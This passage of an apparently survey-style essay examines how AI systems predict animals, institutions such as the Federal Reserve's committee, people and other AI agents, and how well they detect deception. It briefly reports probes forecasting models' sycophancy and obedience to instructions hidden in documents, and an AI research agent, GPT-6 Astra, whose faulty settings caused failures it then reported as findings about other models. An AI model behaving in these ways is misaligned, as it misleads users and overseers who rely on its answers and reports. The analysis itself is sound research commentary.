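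A frontier model that judged difficulty by its own experience would expect a rat to find the shuttle box much harder than the maze. The rodent estimates are the same for both. (The shuttle-box figure comes from rats that exercised, and inactive rats avoided the shock about 53% of the time, which is still more than most of the frontier models managed.)

The text versions also remove much of what the animals perceive. The maze has no scent trails, and a negative number replaces the shock. In the Morris water maze, a mouse must find a platform hidden under the water, but in the text version a visible symbol marks the platform. A model that does well there has solved a different problem from the mouse's, so its score is weak evidence of whether it could predict a mouse.

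### Predicting an animal without its record

None of these experiments tests whether a language model can predict an animal's behavior from a description of its situation. In the gambling study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o predicted a monkey's choices without a record of its behavior, but the researchers compared those predictions only with people's choices, so the study doesn't show how accurate they are for monkeys.

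Models' moral attitudes to animals don't show how well they can predict what animals will do. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave language models 1,003 statements that treat animals as less important because of their species, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% to be morally wrong. When Jotautaitė and colleagues described an animal as more mentally capable than a human, the models tended to save the animal first. If a model makes such choices using its own estimate of an animal's abilities, an inaccurate estimate could affect whom it saves.

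A direct test could use animal experiments published after a language model's training data ends. The model would read a description of the apparatus and the animal's previous training, then predict how often the animal would make each choice. Its predictions should be more accurate than both the average result for related species and the result expected of a person in the same position.

The most revealing tests would change something that matters to the animal but not to a person, or the reverse. Wiping the scent from a maze makes little difference to a person but could remove a rat's best clue to where it has been. Switching from darkness to dim red light matters a great deal to a person but much less to a mouse, which sees red light poorly. A language model that expected the light to affect a rodent more than the scent would be predicting human behavior.

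## How well do language models predict institutions?

A predictor can understand every member of a committee and still get the committee's decision wrong, because the decision also depends on how the committee combines its members' views. Language models could therefore mispredict the regulator in the hospital case, even though it is made up of people and the models were trained on a great deal of text about people.

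### Why an institution is not a large person

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a supplier owes a hospital damages. The supplier is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the supplier broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the supplier break its terms? | Is the supplier liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
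| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's views are consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective views if it accepts any consistent set of individual views, treats all members alike and treats all the questions alike.

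A predictor that treats the court as one reasonable person will predict that the hospital wins, since the court accepts that there was a valid contract and that the supplier broke it. The supplier wins by two votes to one if the judges vote on the outcome, but the hospital wins if they vote on the two issues separately and base the verdict on those votes.

The regulator could surprise the purchasing agent in the same way. Suppose a panel of five may approve the new pump only if its dosing is accurate, its alarms work and its software is secure. Three members each doubt that a different requirement is met, and the other two have no doubts. Each requirement then has the support of four members, but if the panel takes a single vote on approval, it rejects the pump by three to two.

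A predictor can treat an institution as a single actor with its own goals and habits, or it can simulate the members and apply the institution's rules to their views. Simulating the members can capture cases like these, but it needs information about each member and gives the predictor more chances to make a mistake.

### Simulating the Federal Reserve

The most thorough tests concern the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. Its rate-setting committee has twelve voting members and normally meets eight times a year. The committee often leaves its interest rate unchanged, so always predicting "no change" is a strong baseline. When it does change the rate, it usually does so by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points).

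In *MiniFed*, Seok, Wen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o mini play five voting members, an economist and a lawyer at each of the eight Fed meetings in 2018. The simulated members presented their views, debated and voted. They were given an internal staff briefing that the Fed publishes only years later, so an outsider couldn't have made these forecasts at the time. The decisions were also several years old when OpenAI trained the model, so its training data may have included them.

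Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FedSight AI*, used GPT-4o to play three types of official instead of named people. The best of their three versions correctly predicted the direction of all 16 Fed interest rate decisions in 2023 and 2024, and got the size of only one wrong. But one of the simulated staff told the simulated officials what financial markets expected. Markets often predict the Fed's decisions well, so a fair test would compare the system's results with those of a forecaster who follows the market's odds.

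The largest test is *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026). For each of 218 Federal Open Market Committee meetings since 2000, Kazinnik and Sinclair gave GPT-4o the economic data available at the time and had it play every voting member, using that member's biography and public statements. The simulated members discussed the economy, then said what rate they wanted. The chair then proposed a rate. If a majority dissented, the committee instead adopted the median of the members' preferred rates.

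The table counts a forecast as correct if it got the direction (rise, cut or no change) right. The last row covers only the most recent meetings in the third study.

| Simulation | Meetings | Correct | Correct if always predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seok and colleagues | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Hou and colleagues | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | 218 | 198 | 144 |
| Kazinnik and Sinclair, from September 2023 | 23 | 18 | 17 |

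The simulation's large advantage over the full period almost disappears in the most recent period. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, so the advantage may partly come from its memory of past decisions. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked it to recall those decisions without any economic data, it recalled 97% of them.

The paper argues that the simulation doesn't rely on this memory. Its average error was 8.2 basis points for decisions made before the training data ends and 9.1 for later ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. And nine of its ten largest errors were on decisions that GPT-4o could recall.

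But the later decisions were easier to predict. The rate fell by a total of 175 basis points over the 22 later meetings, so predicting no change each time would have given an average error of about 8.0 basis points (175/22). For the earlier meetings, the published figures imply an error of about 13.1 for the same baseline. The simulation therefore did much better than the baseline on decisions that could have been in GPT-4o's training data, and slightly worse on the later ones, which could not have been.

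This doesn't prove that memory explains the earlier success. The later period includes only six cuts, and the simulation doesn't round its rates to the Fed's usual steps, so even a correct forecast of no change often counts as a small error. Over the full period, the simulation also got the direction right in 92% of the meetings where the Fed changed the rate, while the baseline never did. Still, the later results are weak evidence that the simulation understands the committee.

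Forecasts made in advance are a cleaner test, but there are only a few so far. In April 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded forecasts of a rate cut that month and a rise in June, but the Fed left the rate unchanged both times. They later corrected the system, and its July forecast, fixed before the meeting, was 3.58%, which amounts to no change. ABA Banking Journal's *Divided FOMC holds rates steady* (2026) reports that the committee did leave its range at 3.5% to 3.75%. The baseline would have been right about all three meetings but wrong about September, when the Fed raised the rate. Kazinnik and Sinclair's April forecast for September was 3.75%, exactly halfway between no change and a quarter-point rise.

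### Right about the committee, wrong about its members

A simulation can predict a committee's decision correctly while getting individual members' votes wrong. In the simulation by Seok and colleagues, the committee reached the same decision as the real one in six of eight meetings, but one simulated member matched the real official's vote in only three.

Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation portrayed Neel Kashkari and Lisa Cook as "doves", officials who tend to favour lower rates. Even in a scenario where a new oil shock pushed up inflation, the simulated pair wanted a rate of about 3.5% on average, slightly below the actual rate. But when inflation stayed high in 2026, the real Kashkari and Cook both wanted a rise. A July statement from the Federal Reserve (2026) lists Kashkari among three members who dissented in favour of a rise. Gioino (2026) reports in *For the first time since 1992,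 a Fed governor and president dissented* that Cook did the same in October.

The simulation may have relied too much on the label, as models do when they portray an autistic student or a depressed patient. It updates members' views from their recent speeches, so a later run might have picked up the change. The error would not have changed the outcome in July, because a majority wanted to leave the rate alone anyway, but it could have reversed the decision in a closer vote.

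### Does simulating the members help?

Simulating discussion among committee members doesn't seem to improve forecasts of the Fed. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) reasonably argues for simulating it because a single model can't represent how members' beliefs develop as they respond to each other. But when Kazinnik and Sinclair replaced the discussion with a formula that combined the members' initial views, the average error fell from 8.3 basis points to 7.5. Discussion mainly made the members agree more, and removing parts of it raised the number of dissents by about 40%.

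Changing the voting rule also made little difference. Kazinnik and Sinclair recalculated the results under several rules, including unanimity, and the average error stayed between 8.2 and 8.7 basis points. The discursive dilemma arises only when committee members disagree in particular ways, and the Fed usually reaches a near-consensus before it votes. A regulator's panel that often splits three to two would be a better test of whether a predictor accounts for procedure.

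Committee membership could matter more. In a simulated period of rising unemployment and high inflation, the Fed's year-end interest rate was 168 basis points higher with four well-known hawks on the committee than with four doves in the same seats. A predictor that treated the Fed as a single actor with fixed habits would miss this difference. Historical data can't directly confirm the simulated figure, though, because the economy changes along with the membership.

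The closest thing to a single-actor method in the study is the Taylor rule, a formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and the state of the economy. Its average error was 39.6 basis points, far worse than predicting no change, probably because it calculates what the rate should be, while the committee moves towards its preferred rate gradually. The result is evidence against treating the Fed as an ideal decision-maker, but not against treating it as one cautious actor. A fairer test would give GPT-4o the same data and ask it what the Fed will do, without simulating any members.

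### Courts and legislatures

Much of the evidence on courts comes from older statistical methods rather than language models. The US Supreme Court reverses the lower court's decision in about 60% of its cases, so always predicting a reversal would be right about that often. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) describes a statistical model that used only information available before each decision and correctly predicted 70.2% of outcomes and 71.9% of justices' votes over almost two centuries.

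The method correctly forecast 71.9% of individual votes and 70.2% of case outcomes. If its errors on individual votes had been independent, the majority of its nine forecasts would have been right about 92% of the time in unanimous cases. The much lower accuracy on case outcomes suggests that the method tended to misjudge whole cases rather than individual justices.

*A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023) instead used a separate statistical model for each justice, based on what people said at the hearing. These models predicted 73% of votes between the 1998 and 2015 terms. Hearings show how the justices are thinking about the case at hand, and a regulator's public meetings might help the purchasing agent in the same way.

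Blind Judgment, an early attempt to simulate the justices with language models, was less successful. Seok and colleagues call its results unsatisfying and attribute them to the limited models of the time.

Researchers have also used language models to simulate legislators, as in *Political Actor Agent* (2024) and *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025). High accuracy on individual votes can be misleading because most legislators usually vote with their party. The natural baseline is therefore to predict that everyone votes with their party.

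A predictor can be right about most individual votes and still get the result wrong. Suppose a bill passes by 55 votes to 45, and a predictor is right about 94 of the 100 legislators. If the other six are all supporters it expected to vote against the bill, it will predict a defeat by 51 to 49. Mistakes in the same direction are likely when one language model plays every legislator, since any misunderstanding of the bill will affect all of them.

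### Wargames

Governments' decisions in a military crisis are harder to study, because crises are rare and the records are often secret. Researchers have instead compared language models with people playing a government in a wargame. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) used a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which each team could choose from 21 actions over two moves. The models available at the time agreed with teams of human experts on about half of the actions. On the rest, they differed from the experts in systematic ways that depended on the model.

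The experiment also compared simulating a team's members with treating the team as a single actor. The model either wrote out the players' discussion before choosing or directly stated what the team would do. The method changed how many actions the simulated teams took and how aggressive they were. The simulated players barely interacted, so their discussions may have added little of what makes a real team different from one person.

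Both versions compared models with human players rather than with a real government. The players were experts, but they had no voters, allies or rival departments to deal with, and no lives depended on their choices. A model could match them perfectly and still be wrong about what a cabinet would do. The Fed studies are better in this respect because they compare predictions with the decisions of a real public body.

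### What forecasting tournaments measure

Forecasting tournaments also test predictions against real events, and many of their questions depend on what a government, court or company will do. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series in which AI systems compete with professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below a team of ten professionals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually.

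The best AI systems can now forecast many events about as well as skilled people do, but this is weaker evidence that they understand institutions. One question in the spring 2026 tournament asked whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. A forecaster could answer it well from news reports and the usual length of the process, without knowing how OpenAI's board makes decisions. Metaculus encourages this approach by instructing its own bots to write down what would happen if nothing changed and then give that outcome extra weight.

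Metaculus published the spring scores by question format. The bots scored 2.5 points lower than the professionals on yes-or-no questions, 5.0 points lower on multiple-choice questions and 3.5 points higher on numerical ones. There were only 9 multiple-choice and 21 numerical questions, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Scores by topic would be more useful here, since a question about a court ruling can have the same format as one about the weather.

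Another benchmark, ForecastBench, shows forecasters the current market price on some questions. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reports a similar result ("superforecasters" are people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments). But *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the concern is reasonable, because a system that copies the market can be very accurate by relying on other people's understanding of the institution.

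A better test of whether a forecaster understands an institution would be to change the institution's rules and keep everything else the same. A researcher could describe the five members of the pump panel and their doubts, then tell the forecaster either that the members vote once on approval or that they vote on each requirement separately. The panel would reject the pump under the first rule and approve it under the second, but a forecast based on how often the regulator approves pumps would be the same under both.

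## Which methods improve predictions of unfamiliar agents?

The best method for predicting an agent depends on what the predictor can find out about it. The purchasing agent may have only a description of how the regulator's panel works. With the supplier's AI, it can make offers and record the replies. If the hospital group ran the supplier's AI itself, the group could also inspect the network's internal activity. More access generally allows better predictions, but few researchers have tested their methods on kinds of agents missing from their data.

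### Training on human experiments

A language model can make some predictions about an agent from a description alone, and more detail helps. *The AI interviewer* mentions interview-based simulations of over 1,000 people that matched their survey answers nearly as reliably as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later. Developers can also train a model on how many other people behaved in experiments, which gives it more information for predicting behavior when the person or task is new.

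The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, a version of the open model Llama 3.1 70B trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). For the training data, the researchers collected 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made over 10 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text.

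Centaur assigned an average probability of about 64% to the choices made by people left out of its training data. Llama without the extra training assigned them 56%, and specialist models from psychology assigned them 57%. These averages are geometric means, converted from the published log scores. The comparison with the specialist models somewhat favours Centaur, because Centaur could adapt to each person's earlier choices, while the specialist models used one set of parameters for everybody.

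Binz and colleagues also tried experiments that differed from the training data.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialist agent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The number of options (three) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The whole subject (logic problems) | 19% | 15% | – |

The specialist model's 38% is barely better than guessing among three options, but its parameters came from a task with only two. Centaur had trained on tasks with two options and tasks with more than three, so a three-option task was fairly similar to its training.

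All of these tests involved predicting people. The closest thing to a test on another kind of agent used an experiment in which participants predicted the moves of human or artificial players in economic games. Centaur predicted the human players' moves with 64% accuracy and the artificial players' with 35%. Binz and colleagues count this gap in Centaur's favour because the original participants also did worse with the artificial players. The low accuracy on artificial players is a bad sign for predicting unfamiliar agents, but this isn't a clean test, because Centaur was trained to answer as a participant would, mistakes included. A model trained to predict the players themselves might have done better.

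Centaur's training method could work for unfamiliar agents even if Centaur itself can't predict them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur could model data from any domain of behaviour, including data that no human produced. The paper presents this as a criticism, because we learn little about the human mind from a method that fits anything. That flexibility would be an advantage for prediction, but somebody would first have to record the new kind of agent making choices. A harder test would be to train one model on people, rats and chatbots, then see how well it predicts monkeys' choices without any further training.

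### Does Centaur understand the tasks?

Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people's behavior by understanding the task they were given. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text of the four tasks on which it had done best. In one of these tasks, people learn which trees to plant in two gardens by pressing I to accept a tree or J to reject it. Liu and Ding removed the instructions in one version, replaced them with an instruction to always answer J in another, and deleted everything except the sequence of key presses in a third.

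Centaur still beat the specialist agent models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading. When only the key presses were left, it beat them on two. Its predictions got worse under every change, so it made some use of the text. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu had already found that it did not need crucial parts of the instructions.

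The misleading instruction seems to be the weakest part of this evidence. Centaur is meant to predict a person's choices, and the record below the instruction showed someone who plainly wasn't pressing J every time, so a good predictor would ignore the instruction too. The result with only key presses is more troubling, because it suggests that some of Centaur's success comes from patterns such as people repeating or alternating their choices. Those patterns are real and help to predict the fortieth choice in a session, but they don't help with the first choice or when the rules have just changed.

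Centaur can also perform too well to resemble a person. Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that it recalls too many digits and has superhuman reaction times.

Some of Centaur's creators have since become more cautious. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) write that they think Centaur can generalise to entirely new experiments to some extent, but that this is still debated. They warn that such models may rely on shortcuts and drift towards predicting the average participant. Centaur's training data comes mostly from Western, educated people in rich countries. A purchasing agent that used Centaur to predict an unusual buyer could therefore make the same mistake as one that relied on a stereotype.

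### Writing programs for an observed agent

A record of the target's own behaviour can replace much of this general knowledge. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 used other models' measured rates to predict those models better than they predicted themselves. But a reader with only a vague impression of the record may miss a simple rule in it, such as the supplier's instruction to refuse every discount above 15%.

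In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write these rules as short Python programs. Their method, ROTE, treats much everyday behaviour as a routine, like waiting for a green light and then crossing, rather than trying to infer what the target wants or believes.

In ROTE, a language model reads a short record of what the target saw and did, and writes many programs that might have produced those actions. ROTE then scores each program by how well it fits the record. At each step, it assigns a probability of 1 − ε to the action the program predicts, where ε is a small allowance for error, and divides ε equally among the other actions. A program's weight is its prior probability multiplied by the probabilities of all the recorded actions. ROTE can swap poorly fitting programs for new ones. To predict the next action, it runs the best programs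 and combines their predictions according to their weights.

Suppose there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1. A correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.02. If two programs start with equal weights, and one gets all 20 recorded moves right while the other gets 18, the first ends up with (0.9/0.02)², or 2,025, times the weight of the second. A short record can therefore be enough to choose between programs, which helps when the target is unfamiliar. Castro and colleagues also used a language model to write programs for people and animals, but they had far longer records to correct it with.

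Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on three kinds of target. The first was scripted agents moving around a grid with walls and coloured blocks. They followed ten handwritten scripts, such as patrolling the walls or carrying a green block to a corner. The second was people acting out the same scripts in the grid, and the third was a language-model agent doing chores in a simulated house. The table gives each method's best accuracy with any of three small language models.

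| Target | ROTE | Asking the language model directly | Inferring beliefs and goals | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several moves ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People, several moves ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Language-model agent, next action | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

ROTE also beat a neural network trained to imitate the targets. But the comparison was weak, because when the targets were people, neither of the other methods in the table did better than guessing. A rule that repeats the target's last action would be a more demanding baseline. Jha and colleagues did check whether ROTE was just exploiting repetition. Its accuracy had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often a target repeated an action, and 0.30 with how often a target returned to an earlier position. They call both correlations extremely low, though 0.30 doesn't seem negligible.

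When 25 people made the same kind of predictions, their accuracy wasn't significantly different from ROTE's. ROTE did better on some repetitive routines, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but people were much better than ROTE at predicting someone moving all the pink blocks to a corner. So ROTE seems weakest when the target is pursuing a goal, which is when the usual approach of attributing beliefs and desires should be most useful.

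There is some evidence that ROTE generalizes. After observing a scripted agent for 20 steps, it could predict the same agent in a new layout without rewriting its programs, although less accurately. It also worked on scripts, people and language-model agents without any training on them, a wider variety than most methods have been tested on. However, Jha and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each dataset, and the best settings differed. Requiring every program to use a strict set of states and rules did not worsen predictions of scripted agents, but it did worsen predictions of the language-model agent. For an unfamiliar agent, researchers would not know in advance how strict to make the programs' structure.

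A more basic limit is that ROTE can only choose among programs the language model generates. If every candidate program for a tick describes what it sees and none mentions smell, one of them will still get the highest weight, because the weights only show how well each program fits compared with the others. A careful user would also check how often the top program's predictions were right, and treat a poor score as a sign that the right explanation may be missing from the candidates.

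### Mistakes as edited programs

Programs can also describe how an agent goes wrong. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to ARC, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The researchers gave a language model a program that solves the puzzle correctly, along with somebody's wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. They ran every edited program and kept those whose output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells on all but the smallest grids.

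In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the odd one out red and every other shape blue. The most common wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red. That rule works for the first two examples but fails on the third, so people who used it may have stopped checking too early.

After LeGris and colleagues removed blank answers, copies and probable slips, edited programs reproduced 49.1% of 7,402 wrong attempts by people. Edited programs reproduced between 51.5% and 62.8% of wrong attempts by two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, depending on the model and how much it reasoned.

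People and models made similar kinds of mistakes, most often relying on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position when the rule depends on which shape is different. The programs behind their errors tended to be simpler than the correct ones. On the puzzles with handwritten solutions, the programs for human errors were 19.1% shorter than those solutions. The method can replace lines but not add them, which biases it toward shorter programs, but it shortened programs by only 5.2% when applied to correct answers. About a fifth of the human errors the method reproduced came from rules that fitted some of the examples but not all. GPT-OSS-120B's rules became simpler still when it reasoned less.

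Despite these similarities, people and models often fail on different puzzles. Success rates across puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and the models, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 among the models. A model that judged a puzzle's difficulty by its own performance would therefore predict other models' results much better than people's.

LeGris and colleagues find each program only after seeing the wrong answer, so their method explains errors but doesn't forecast new ones. Usually at least two different programs produced the same answer, and those programs could give different outputs for the next grid. Knowing that someone chose the rightmost shape is also little help in predicting what they will do in a puzzle about rotation. To forecast errors, one could apply the common types of error to a puzzle nobody has tried and list the wrong answers that result. If people's actual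 mistakes appeared on that list much more often than on a list made with random edits, the error patterns would have predictive value. Repeating the test on an agent whose errors weren't used to find the patterns would show whether they carry over.

### Training a copy of the target

Someone with a copy of the target's network can train the copy to forecast the original's behavior. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) did this in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* with two small reasoning models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B. They ran the target many times on each problem to measure how often it repeated its answer and how often the answer changed when they deleted part of the prompt. They then trained the copy, which they call a Behavior Forecaster, to predict both rates from the output of a single run, which included the target's written reasoning.

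They compared it with two much larger models that read the same reasoning but had no training on the target. The table gives rank correlations between the forecasts and what Qwen3.5-2B did, where 1 means the forecasts ranked every case correctly.

| Forecast | Behavior Forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of deleting part of the prompt | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Chance of repeating the answer | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

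Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning contains information that an ordinary reader misses. Their tests on OLMo clearly support this for repeated answers, where removing the reasoning lowered the forecaster's correlation from 0.57 to 0.32. For deleted parts of the prompt, the correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.71 when the forecaster could still reread the prompt after the answer. Most of what the forecaster had learned there evidently didn't depend on the reasoning.

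It's also unclear how similar the copy's starting weights must be to the target's. A network of the same design that started from random weights did worse, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.48 instead of 0.72 and 0.57. But random weights also lack everything a model learns from ordinary text. Starting from a different company's trained model would better test whether the target's own weights matter. When OLMo read its own reasoning without extra training, it predicted itself less well than either of the larger models predicted it, so being the target gave it no obvious advantage.

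The forecaster didn't transfer very well even to new questions for the same target. Levy and colleagues trained it on two of three sets of problems (maths, logic and fact-checking) and tested it on the third. Its correlations for repeated answers were 0.24 for fact-checking, 0.12 for maths and almost zero for logic. Up to 600 further training steps on the new problems raised them to 0.54, 0.19 and 0.44. A different target would presumably need a new forecaster, trained on thousands of runs. The supplier is unlikely to let a customer copy its AI's weights and may not even show the AI's reasoning.

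### Reading internal activity

Researchers with access to a running network can look for signs of what it will do. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, studied four open reasoning models and six behaviours, including refusing a request, siding with a user who is in the wrong, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. They stopped a model after each sentence of its reasoning and let it finish ten times from that point to estimate how likely the behaviour was. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict that likelihood from the network's activity at that point.

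The probes were right 64% to 91% of the time about whether a behaviour was more likely than not. In every case, their probability estimates were also more accurate than always guessing the average.

A probe trained to recognise a behaviour in finished answers poorly predicted whether the behaviour would occur, especially early in the reasoning. A monitor that detects agreement well in transcripts of past negotiations may therefore give little warning that a model is about to agree in a live one.

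Each of these probes depends on the network it was trained on, because the same pattern of activity can mean different things in different networks. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, partly overcame this limitation. They trained a system to use a model's activity while reading a prompt to forecast its average activity while answering. For Qwen3.5-9B, the forecasts had an R-squared of 0.86. Forecasts of Qwen3.5's activity based instead on an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, reading the same prompts still reached 0.81. For Gemma 4, which comes from a different company, the older model's activity gave 0.82, compared with 0.85 for Gemma's own.

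So one model's response to a prompt contains a lot of information about another's. Much of that information is probably the topic, since any two models asked about tax law will write about tax law. The forecasts were much worse at predicting which prompts would make Gemma's answers vary, and He and Jiralerspong didn't test whether activity from one model could predict another's misbehaviour. They also needed the target's own activity on up to 100,000 prompts to train the system, so the older model can stand in for the target only after someone with full access has recorded how the two correspond.

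The other targets offer even less access to their internal workings. Neuroscientists can record from a monkey's brain in a laboratory, but not from a wild octopus deciding whether to flee. An institution's drafts and internal briefings are probably the nearest equivalent to a brain recording, but like the Federal Reserve's, they may be released too late to help with prediction.

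## Would an AI system notice deception by an agent unlike itself?

Few of the targets in these experiments had any reason to mislead the predictor, but a supplier's AI in a negotiation may have one. Suppose it tells the purchasing agent that only 600 infusion pumps are left. If the figure is wrong, the supplier's AI may be lying, or it may have read an old stock list. To tell which, the purchasing agent needs an agent model to judge what the supplier's AI believed.

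### What detection requires

The purchasing agent needs to know how the supplier's AI behaves when it is honest and what it would gain by lying. Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, shows where each of these matters:

odds of a lie = (odds before the evidence) × P(evidence | lying) / P(evidence | honest).

The possible gain affects the odds before the evidence, and the speaker's honest behaviour determines the bottom of the fraction.

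Suppose the purchasing agent estimates a 2% chance that a seller is lying about stock. It asks about the pumps three times and gets the same answer, word for word. From a person, that would suggest a rehearsed story. If 40% of liars repeat themselves this way and only 5% of honest people do, the repetition is 8 times as likely from a liar, and the chance of a lie rises from 2% to 14%. But if the supplier's AI answers such questions from a template, it may repeat itself 40% of the time when it is honest too. The repetition is then equally likely whether or not it is lying, and the chance should stay at 2%. Asking the supplier's AI how it behaves when honest won't help much, because models tend to describe themselves flatteringly.

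An AI system can also miss a lie because it overlooks the other agent's motive for telling it. Suppose the supplier earns more from an older pump, so its managers have told their AI to say that the new one has nearly sold out. A purchasing agent that assumes sellers always want to sell what the customer asks for might put the chance of this lie at 0.1%, when 10% would be reasonable. Evidence that is eight times as likely if the seller is lying would raise the 10% estimate to 47%, but the 0.1% estimate to only 0.8%.

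Each source of error in an agent model can make an honest speaker look guilty or a liar look innocent.

| Error in the agent model | An honest speaker looks guilty if it | A liar looks innocent if it |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Says what the judge would say only when lying | Lies for a reason the judge has never had |
| Generic picture | Is unusual for its class | Writes like a typical honest member |
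| Assumed rationality | Makes a mistake that happens to benefit it | Tells a lie that gains it nothing |

A judge can also cause the odd behaviour it observes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models for the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge that made the same mistake in a negotiation could think a reply was evasive when its own settings had cut the reply short.

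### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose the supplier's AI makes 1,000 statements and 20 are lies. A detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest statements will catch 16 lies and flag 49 of the 980 honest statements. Only 16 of its 65 alarms, about 25%, will be correct.

If the speaker is unfamiliar and the detector catches only 40% of its lies, the detector raises 57 alarms, of which 8 (14%) are correct, and misses 12 lies. If the speaker's honest habits are also unfamiliar, and the detector therefore flags 15% of honest statements, only 8 of 155 alarms are correct.

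Most of this difference doesn't show up in overall accuracy. The detector that catches 80% of lies classifies 94.7% of statements correctly, and the one that catches 40% classifies 93.9% correctly. A detector that labels every statement honest classifies 98% correctly.

An alarm that is right a quarter of the time is still useful, because a lie is about 12 times as likely after the alarm as before it. Such an alarm would justify calling the supplier's warehouse but not breaking off the deal.

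### Judging people's lies

Language models have mostly been poor at judging whether people are lying, and early ones were too trusting. In Markowitz and Hancock (2024), *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, people judged 59% to 64% of statements to be true, depending on the instructions, and were right 50% to 53% of the time, while models judged 67% to 99% to be true. Reasoning seems to somewhat reduce this tendency to believe, called truth bias. Barkett and colleagues (2025), cited in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), found that reasoning models judged an average of 59.3% of statements to be true, compared with 71.0% for other models, though the difference varied between models.

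But models are more likely to judge some people truthful than others. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash judge whether people in recordings were lying. It did best when people talked about their feelings towards friends, where it was correct 57.7% of the time and judged most of them truthful. When people were interrogated about cheating, it judged more than three quarters of them to be lying. The model seems to have applied a generic picture of people under interrogation, which honest people who deny cheating don't fit.

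*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a university news article about the research, reports that in one experiment the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. It caught most lies only because it labeled nearly everyone a liar. According to the study's preprint, accuracy fell to 15.9% in a test with a realistic share of liars, as one would expect from this bias when most people are honest.

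A larger experiment distinguishes models' tendency to suspect lies from their skill at detecting them. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four models 700 statements by people, about half of them lies. The statements included hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. The models judged every statement under each of seven theories of deception, once with passages from the research on that theory and once without, for a total of 39,200 judgments.

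The models were right 54.6% of the time, and the added passages made no difference to accuracy. The choice of theory changed how suspicious the models were far more than how accurate they were. The models judged only 32.2% of statements to be true under the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details that others could check, but 88.1% under truth-default theory, which holds that people are mostly honest and mostly believe each other. Average accuracy stayed between 50.9% and 58.8% across the theories. According to Markowitz and Levine, a theory gave the models a rule for deciding when the text offered little evidence, but no new information about who was lying.

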